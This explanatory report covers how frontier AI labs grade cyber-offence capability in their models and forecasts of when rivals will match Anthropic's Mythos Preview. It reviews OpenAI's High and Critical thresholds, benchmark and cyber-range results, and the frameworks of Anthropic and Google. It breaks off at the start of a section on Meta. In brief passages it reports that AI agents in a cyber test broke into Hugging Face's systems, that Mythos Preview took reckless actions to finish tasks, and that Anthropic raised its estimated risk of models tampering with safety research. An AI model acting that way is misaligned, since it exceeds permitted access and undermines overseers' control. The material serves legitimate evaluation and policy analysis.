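# "High" cybersecurity risk ratings at frontier AI labs, and how long rivals take to match the capability

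## The warning, the forecast and the terms they use

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them grade each new model on how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. If the grade is high, the company must add safeguards or limit who may use the model. Each company sets out these rules in a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires new safeguards. These policies bind only the company that adopts them, so their effect depends partly on how soon a competitor releases a model with the same capabilities.

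On 10 December 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, warned in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High for cybersecurity, the second-highest level on the company's own scale. On 7 April 2026, its competitor Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's frontier red team (the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities), forecast in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that other AI companies would release models with similar powers in six to eighteen months.

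High is a level that one company, OpenAI, has defined in writing, and OpenAI must apply safeguards once a model reaches it. Graham's range is one official's estimate, with no published method.

### Flaws, exploits and the models that find them

Suppose a hotel chain fits the same electronic lock to every bedroom door, and a design mistake makes the lock open for the wrong card under some rare condition. The mistake is a flaw, which security specialists also call a bug or a vulnerability. The flaw is a zero-day while nobody who could repair the lock knows about it. An exploit is a gadget or a sequence of steps that uses the flaw to open a door. A patch is the corrected part that the manufacturer sends out after learning of the problem, and it protects only the doors on which somebody has installed it. Software works in much the same way, except that one program may run on millions of machines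 and an exploit is very easy to copy.

The research group Epoch AI treats finding a flaw in software (a vulnerability) and building a tool that takes advantage of it (an exploit) as separate abilities, and notes that an attacker needs both.

Testers use two kinds of exercise to measure these abilities. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a token, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable system, and participants prove they broke in by retrieving it. These exercises mostly measure isolated skills. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can safely watch an entire break-in, from first entry to final target, and see whether a person or a model can combine many of those skills.

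How a developer releases a model matters as much here as the model's skill. Customers can use a closed model only through a service the developer controls, so the developer can inspect each request and turn people away. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone can then download them, modify the model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't inspect requests or refuse users. Mythos Preview is a closed model available to unusually few customers.

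Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the finder plans to report it or exploit it. A working exploit can also help defenders, because it proves that the flaw is real and shows the software's maker how urgent the repair is. In its December warning, OpenAI wrote that defensive and offensive work often draw on the same knowledge and techniques, and concluded that it could not rely on restricting knowledge alone. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to patch or exploit flaws. General improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both.

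Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes, are a precedent that favours defenders. When they first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course eventually, though they think the transition may be rough. One difficulty is that an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to get a repair written, checked and installed. On the day of the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched.

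### What OpenAI's scores measured

OpenAI supported its December warning with two capture-the-flag results. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks, scored 76% in November. The company expected later models to continue this trend. It defined High in plain terms that day as a model that can either develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

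The Axios headline *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* presented a capability level as a risk level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework that defines the term, High describes what a model can do. OpenAI may still release such a model once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risk of severe harm. The framework also requires safeguards during development, but only at Critical, the level above High.

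The test does not quite support reading the rise from 27% to 76% in three months as a near-tripling of skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document for the November model, describes a test built from public challenges of professional difficulty. Each required at least two linked steps that nobody could copy from a textbook. The model had a Linux computer with common security tools. OpenAI ran sixteen attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds.

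Allowing twelve attempts can greatly raise a model's score. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a challenge on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in twelve is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. In principle, then, a model could score in the seventies while failing almost nine times in ten. An attacker can keep trying if nobody is monitoring the target, but on a monitored system the first failed attempt may alert defenders, who can then block further attempts.

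OpenAI said a main cause of the better results was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's ability to condense its earlier work and carry on when it has filled its working memory. Fouad Matin of OpenAI likewise told Axios that the "forcing function" for the warning was models' ability to work for long periods. He added that brute-force attacks of this kind are easier to defend against, and that any defended environment would catch them "pretty easily".

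Other tests of the same two models gave a different picture. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite capture-the-flag competitions, and in one of the hardest events of the year it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human field. This is the model that scored 27% on OpenAI's challenges. Irregular, an outside company that tests models for offensive ability, set both models 41 challenges of its own:

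| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (18) | 17 | 17 |
| Medium (17) | 11 | 9 |
| Hard (6) | 1 | 0 |

On these numbers the newer model was no better and perhaps slightly worse. The most likely explanation is a difference in elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability with tools, prompts and computing budget. Irregular had little time to experiment with the feature that lets the model work for long stretches, whereas OpenAI let the model fill its working memory up to ten times. Differences between the two sets of challenges may also explain some of the gap. A capture-the-flag percentage means little without the challenge set and the number of tries. The jump to 76% is better evidence of a trend within OpenAI's own test than of a tripling in what an attacker could do.

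OpenAI did not rate the model with the 76% score as High. Its internal safety group found that the model had not met the criteria. The company considered excellent results on three tests, including capture-the-flag, necessary but not sufficient for the rating. Capture-the-flag challenges follow attack paths that their designers laid out in advance, and OpenAI's cyber range at the time had no defenders to interrupt the model.

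The December warning did not say when the first High model would arrive, as Axios pointed out. About eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first launch that the company was treating as High for cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI went further and said it could no longer rule out Critical for a coming model.

### What Graham forecast

Axios paraphrased Graham's estimate of six to eighteen months and reported no calculation behind it. It quoted him directly only on the need for the security industry to understand that "these capabilities may come soon". Anthropic gave no number of months in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), but wrote that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to people with no commitment to deploying them safely. Graham also signed the technical post by Carlini and colleagues,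 who argue from the recent trend. They write that a few months earlier, language models could exploit only fairly unsophisticated flaws, and a few months before that, they could not identify any nontrivial ones.

That argument has some force. If the skill came from general improvements and not from a secret hacking technique, then every competitor working on better coding and reasoning is moving toward it, whether or not it wants a model that can attack computers. But the argument does not explain why the range should be six to eighteen months. Graham also attached no probability to the range. He may have meant the earliest and latest dates he could imagine, or only the span he thought most likely. A match in month five or month nineteen would count against him much more heavily if he meant the earliest and latest dates.

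The capability that competitors had to match is also loosely defined. In an Anthropic experiment, Carlini and colleagues asked models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, so a competitor's model could equal Mythos Preview at finding them and remain far behind at exploiting them. It is unclear whether such a model would have "similar powers".

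The word "release" is just as vague. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to a few dozen organisations, for defensive use. If a limited launch like that counts, the lower end of Graham's range was in doubt on the day he gave it, because the same Axios story cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. If only a public launch counts, Graham was forecasting something that Anthropic had not done either.

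The forecast could refer to when one competitor will match Mythos Preview, when several will, or when anyone will be able to download an equally capable model. These events could happen far apart, and they have different consequences. If one competitor matches it, two companies have the capability and both can still choose their customers. If several do, access depends on whichever company is least careful. Once an equally capable open-weight model is released, no company can choose who uses it. Graham spoke of other companies, in the plural, releasing models, which fits the second reading best, although a reader could fairly count the first such release as the start of what he described. He did not mention open weights, so a downloadable model from another company would count towards his forecast, but the forecast does not require one.

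Anthropic later published a company estimate in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026). It expected "many other AI companies" to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. This estimate covers more companies than Graham's, but it concerns when they will have such models, not when they will release them. Anthropic gave no method for this estimate either.

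### The separate question of open-weight models

The estimate for open-weight models came from Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo who now works at the software security company Corridor. In an interview on the day of the Mythos announcement for Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, he said he thought there were "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up with the leading models "in bug finding". He did not explain how he reached that figure either.

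| Estimate | What would happen | Range | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, in Axios | Other AI companies release models with similar powers | 6 to 18 months from 7 April 2026 | October 2026 to October 2027 |
| Stamos, in Platformer | Open-weight models catch up in bug finding | About 6 months from 7 April 2026 | About October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Many other AI companies have models of the same class | 6 to 12 months from 2 June 2026 | December 2026 to June 2027 |

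Stamos and Graham were describing different achievements, which would explain why Stamos seems to expect open-weight models to arrive at the very start of Graham's window. Stamos was talking only about finding bugs, and his comparison was with the leading models in general. A few days later, in a story from Michigan Public (2026), he said that language models had already passed human ability at bug finding, and he traced the rise in the quality of security reports to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. An open-weight model could therefore meet his standard and still fall well short of Mythos Preview.

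Stamos also said that every ransomware gang would then be able to find and weaponise flaws. The Firefox experiment suggests that weaponising them takes more than the capability he had forecast, since Opus 4.6 found plenty of flaws but could exploit hardly any of them unaided. A skilled criminal might do that part by hand, but not every gang has that skill.

He also said that gangs with a downloaded model would leave no traces for law enforcement to find. The company behind a closed model can monitor requests, block an answer, pass a suspicious request to a weaker model or take action against the account, all of which OpenAI listed among its safeguards in December 2025. These safeguards do not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, so such a model could be the better choice for a criminal even if it is somewhat weaker.

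## How OpenAI decides that a model is "High" or "Critical"

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which of its models are capable enough to need safeguards. It published the original framework in December 2023 and a second version on 15 April 2025. When OpenAI first rated a model Critical for cybersecurity, in September 2026, it still quoted the April 2025 definition almost word for word.

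### The two definitions

A model can reach each level in two ways. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. A hardened target is a system whose owners have set it up to resist attack, for instance by switching off services they don't need.

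OpenAI rates a model Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find zero-days in many hardened systems of real-world importance and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from beginning to end against hardened targets.

The two levels differ mainly in how hard the target is and how new the attack is, since both definitions include attacks that run without people. OpenAI's general rule is that a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical one opens a route with no ready precedent. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's concern at High is that familiar attacks will become much more numerous, and at Critical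 that a lone actor could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

OpenAI's description of High in its December 2025 warning doesn't quite match the framework. "Well-defended systems" sounds like a harder target than the framework's "reasonably hardened" ones, but the warning also covered help with an intrusion, whereas both examples in the framework involve automation. A model that lets a skilled intruder work twice as fast but can't finish a break-in by itself would probably be High under the December wording. To rate it High under the framework, someone would have to argue that the extra speed removes a bottleneck.

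### From a threat model to a rating

OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. It tracks an ability closely only if the path to harm is plausible and measurable, the harm would be severe, nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or beyond repair. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reviews and approves each threat model.

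OpenAI then runs every new frontier model through automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations because staff can repeat them at each release. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. They use its highest settings, the best tools and a version that almost never refuses, since a refusal could be mistaken for a lack of skill. Before testing, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score which suggests that the model may have reached the level in question.

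Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, where human experts or outside assessors check whether the automated scores reflect what the model can do. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. Leadership can also decide without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

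OpenAI bases the rating on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than on any single score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the first model rated Critical, suggests that the company leaves more to judgment in cybersecurity than in biology. For each biology test still in use, OpenAI gives an indicative threshold and explains where it came from. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, for example, the threshold is 54%, based on the results of 19 scientists who took the same test. OpenAI's discussion of the cyber tests gives no thresholds, so readers can see how far Astra outscored the previous model but not what score would have been enough for Critical.

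### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails to build a working zero-day exploit for a hardened browser, for example, might have succeeded with better tools or a longer run. The company can therefore have good reason to apply the safeguards for a level before it has evidence that the model reached it.

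OpenAI gave the first High rating, to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, as a precaution. It wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but it could not rule the possibility out. Seven months later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) still described the model as the first that the company had "treated as" High.

OpenAI's tests made this kind of rating likely sooner or later. OpenAI regarded excellent results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be High, so a poor result on any of them was a reason to keep the model below High, as long as the testers had tried hard enough. Once a model did well on all three, OpenAI could no longer tell from these tests whether it was High, and had to either find harder tests or assume that it was.

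The framework doesn't list "cannot rule out" among the Safety Advisory Group's possible findings. But under the framework, OpenAI should start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and should treat a model that is forecast to reach Critical with extreme caution.

OpenAI rated Astra in two separate, public steps. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. OpenAI immediately tightened its controls on the model and paused internal work that didn't meet them. On 1 September, after more tests, it said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later.

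The two findings have nearly the same effect on what OpenAI does, since the company began adding safeguards after the weaker one. But they provide quite different evidence about the model. A competitor's model that equals GPT-5.3-Codex on every test has matched a model that OpenAI never showed to be High, while one that equals Astra has matched some concrete achievements.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High

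Before Astra, OpenAI's strongest model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company rated High. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that Sol could find flaws and build pieces of exploits, but in tests could not carry out an autonomous attack from beginning to end against a hardened target. Sol therefore did not reach Critical, since both routes to that rating require a model to complete the work on its own.

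OpenAI used six automated tests for Astra, four public and two internal. One of the public tests, ExploitBench, requires a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into exploits. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but this may be the least informative of the six results. OpenAI warned that the model's exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

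OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI said only that Astra did much better than Sol on it. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the technology company noze, puts Astra's score at 39.0% and treats the gap between that and 100% as a measure of how much the recent flaws matter. Some of that gap probably comes from the scoring. On the original test, a perfect score required one full success in five attempts at each flaw. On the new one, 39% of 20 flaws would be 7.8 flaws, so the figure can't be a count of flaws exploited at least once. It is most likely an average over repeated attempts, which is a stricter measure. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the new test, and it cannot have remembered those from its training data.

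ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws, is graded more strictly. A model gets credit only if it runs its own code on the target through the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses in its own systems. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten of the challenges and Sol solved one.

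The rating rests more heavily on two trials that OpenAI's experts supervised. They asked Astra to use zero-days to compromise a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, both hardened. The model had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. This restriction matters because people who use AI to look for flaws normally steer it a lot, and a Critical rating requires a model that doesn't need steering.

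Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, which took 12 more hours. In the second trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to get full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's two descriptions of this trial differ slightly. According to the 1 September announcement, Astra combined several flaws, but according to the system card, it found several and used one.

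Irregular, which had also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ran its own trials before the release. In FrontierCyber, its largest set of tests, Irregular gives a model a goal to achieve on real software or hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. The scores below come from OpenAI's system card and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
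| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code, best of four tries) | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks with many stages, average success) | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion challenges (average success) | Irregular | 51% | 52% |

Astra was clearly the stronger attacker on every measure except evasion. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the company's hardest group, Elite. On Irregular's results alone, Astra looks more like a very strong High model than a Critical one.

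Those seven failures are limited evidence. A model with a one-in-three chance at each such challenge would fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular also predicted the difficulty of its challenges poorly. Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones and 17% of the Hard ones, and Astra did better on the Hard ones (39%) than on the Medium ones (30%). Unlike OpenAI, Irregular allowed no internet access. The two sets of results are compatible if Astra can defeat some hardened systems when it has a day or two and dozens of helpers. But the definition requires defeating "many" such systems, and OpenAI's expert trials covered two.

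### The outside check on Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a more direct check. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers AISI's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. In April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an older range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company.

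*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tested Astra, the older Sol, and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November and also rated Critical.

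| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | All 11 completed | All 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

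These figures don't have the problem of OpenAI's old capture-the-flag percentage, which counted one success in twelve attempts as a solution. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing that, so Astra's true rate on this range is probably higher than 78%. Sol's failures on the same network also support OpenAI's decision to put the two models at different levels.

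AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right way to test for a capability rating, because the rating is about what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public could get from the released product.

Two other features of the test made the models look more capable. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The lack of defenders may matter more than it seems, because an intruder who needs 15 or 40 hours gives a watchful company a long time to notice, and evasion was the only skill in Irregular's tests at which Astra was no better than Sol. The head start weakens the claim that Astra could have broken in from the intended starting point, but it affects the comparison with Sol less,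 provided that Sol had the same advantage.

AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results also fill a gap in OpenAI's evidence, because the browser and operating-system trials covered zero-days in single pieces of software, while Zero Energy required a whole attack on a network. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, none of which it had seen in its ranges before. That behaviour comes close to the "novel strategies" in OpenAI's definition, although a network without defenders counts as a hardened target only if the term is read generously.

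### Objections to the method

OpenAI writes the definitions, chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the results mean. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can overrule them, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The company also adjusts how it scores tests. For Astra, it replaced the public grader of SEC-bench Pro, a test of how well models find flaws, after concluding that the grader made mistakes, and it reported the problem to the test's maintainer. The change may well have made the scores more accurate, but it also meant that OpenAI was changing how its own model was graded.

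OpenAI's decisions are subject to partial checks. The board can reverse a decision, employees can report breaches of the framework, and the company promises to publish its reasoning. It also promises to use outside testers, but only when it judges that a model warrants deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch site, calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified". Its main complaint is that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and that the framework therefore isn't much of a commitment.

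OpenAI does not seem to have rated Astra leniently. It chose the stricter rating, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and published Irregular's finding that no attack on a fully hardened target had succeeded, which a sceptic could use against that rating. A company also gains some prestige from announcing a model of unprecedented power, so a severe rating isn't purely a disadvantage. It would be more worrying if OpenAI wrongly placed a model below a threshold. Outsiders would find that error harder to notice, since AISI's Zero Energy results appeared about three months after Astra's release.

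OpenAI's tests quickly become too easy for its models. By September 2026 it had retired the capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, which it had used to assess High, because its models scored too well for the results to be useful. Scores on two of the six automated tests it used for Astra had already reached 100% (ExploitBench) and 99.2% (SRE-Bench), so those tests can't show how much better the next model is. OpenAI responded by writing tests with newer flaws and relying more on expert trials. This keeps the evidence meaningful, but the expert trials are slow, few and hard for others to repeat. OpenAI withheld the names of the products and the details of the exploits, which was sensible because the flaws might still have been unpatched.

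The definitions leave room for argument where the levels meet. OpenAI has not published a measure of how hardened a "hardened" target must be, or how many systems count as "many". The browser trial shows that testing is difficult too. OpenAI's own experts chose a target as an example of hardened software and learned only afterwards that their copy lacked some of its protections. They then repeated the attack on the public release, which they would have needed to do even under a stricter definition. OpenAI calls for a judgement on all the evidence because it doesn't claim that the definitions settle hard cases. Two careful people could still read the same results and disagree about Astra's level.

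OpenAI's scale also stops at Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in a little over a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra needed and for about 40% of the cost, yet both models have the same rating. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to models approaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's announcement also came after AI agents taking one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI rated Astra under the existing definitions.

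## How other developers classify cyber risk

No other leading developer grades cyber ability on OpenAI's scale. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold. Google DeepMind has a single cyber level, and Meta has levels called "high" and "critical" that it defines differently from OpenAI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that have each written and published their own safety framework, including xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

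### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four capability thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another if it can substitute for the few experts able to develop new ones. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that can automate the work of top research teams. None of the four covers helping a customer break into computers. The policy's changelog, which goes back to September 2023, lists new thresholds for weapons and for AI research but none for cyber.

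The most likely reason is Anthropic's narrow definition of catastrophe. The policy is about the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a wave of ransomware could do enormous damage without being that severe. But Anthropic evidently thinks some cyberattacks could be that severe. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legally requiring developers to test their models for four categories of catastrophic risk, including offensive cyber operations.

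Anthropic does classify cyber ability, but in a separate document from the policy that it says contains its "most central measures" against catastrophic risk. That document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with a California law, SB 53. Anthropic says the framework covers "cyber offense" and has a tiered system for evaluating models.

Adding a cyber threshold to the main policy would also matter less now than before the rewrite. Anthropic used to commit not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. A cyber threshold would now mainly oblige Anthropic to analyse cyber misuse in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Those reports currently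 only have to cover the four listed dangers.

Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss hacking by the model itself. In its report on Mythos Preview, the company assessed the risk that a model might tamper with the systems of an organisation using it, for example by altering the results of safety research. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents that involved its models.

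That "low" isn't comparable to OpenAI's High, because Anthropic was estimating how likely its models are to cause harm by acting on their own, while OpenAI grades what a model could do for someone who directs it. A model could be very good at cyberattacks and still pose a very low risk in Anthropic's sense if it never attacks anything without being told to.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

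In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic said it decided against a general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", and mainly because of its cybersecurity skills. Logan Graham made the same case in Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing*, saying the capabilities were so strong that people would have to prepare for security very differently than in past decades.

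Anthropic also stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a LessWrong post, drew a dispute over what that statement meant. The critical reading was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. A commenter offered a milder reading, that Anthropic meant the model posed a specific threat rather than the general danger of an overly powerful AI. The milder reading fits the policy's text better, but it still means that the policy imposed no requirement for a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

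Anthropic therefore relied on its own discretion. Version 3.1 of the policy took effect on 2 April 2026, five days before the company announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this version clarified that the company remains free to take measures such as pausing development even when the policy doesn't require them, which was already true of version 3.0. Although a voluntary decision can be as cautious as a compulsory one, outsiders have no rule to check it against, and Anthropic could have reversed its decision the next week without breaking any commitment.

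Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggests further motives, including the concern that the model might do damage in the hands of well-meaning users. Anthropic had recorded a few dozen significant internal incidents in which Mythos Preview took reckless measures to finish a task, although the worst involved earlier versions. The company warned its partners not to use the model where such behaviour could cause harm that is hard to undo.

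Another possible reason is a shortage of computing capacity. Mythos Preview cost five times as much to use as Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was already limiting customers' usage at busy times. Understanding AI also raises the possibility that Anthropic wanted to keep competitors from learning from its best model.

A shortage of computing capacity may well have affected the timing of the release, but it doesn't explain the terms. A company with only that problem can raise its price and sell to whoever pays. Anthropic instead limited partners to cybersecurity work and gave away $100 million in credits. The theory about competitors is even weaker, since Google and Microsoft were among the partners.

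Anthropic has made similar decisions since. It released one model in two versions. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed its next model to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could delay it further if progress was unsatisfactory by January. The main policy contains no cyber threshold that could have required any of these steps.

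### Google DeepMind's single level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) uses Critical Capability Levels. To define one, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum set of abilities the model would need. A model reaches the only cyber level, "Cyber uplift level 1", if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

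Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 2%. This adds 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, in expected harm. A model that enables 10,000 extra attacks a year costing $100,000 each adds the same amount, though Google might not count those as "high impact". The definition includes neither a dollar threshold for severe harm nor a method for estimating the probabilities, so two analysts with the same test results could easily disagree.

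Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level to identify models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. It bases the threshold on test results, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the level and plans a response, usually adding safeguards. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the level itself.

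If Google concludes that the model is still far from the level, it may instead move the alert threshold. This is reasonable, since an alarm that sounds constantly is useless. But a company under commercial pressure could also keep moving the threshold, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from a justified change. The framework gives no score for the cyber alert.

The April version added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe risks. Google DeepMind introduced them only "in certain domains", which do not include cyber. Google therefore has no equivalent of the step from High to Critical, and a model that barely reaches the cyber level gets the same grade as one that can break into hardened systems unaided. Google requires safeguards against cyber misuse only for releases outside the company. For use by its own staff and for further development,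 it relies on measures to keep the model from being stolen or altered.

Google recommends "Security level 2+" for those measures. This is the second level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model with strong cyber capabilities, but argues that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage, so the benefits of stricter security would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation.

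Google considers competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. If another company already offers a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them as soon as its model matches the others' capability.

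Google does not name the people who make these decisions, referring instead to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the update an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

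Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent. In version 2 of its safety framework, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company lists three catastrophic cyber outcomes and describes a "threat scenario" that could lead to each:
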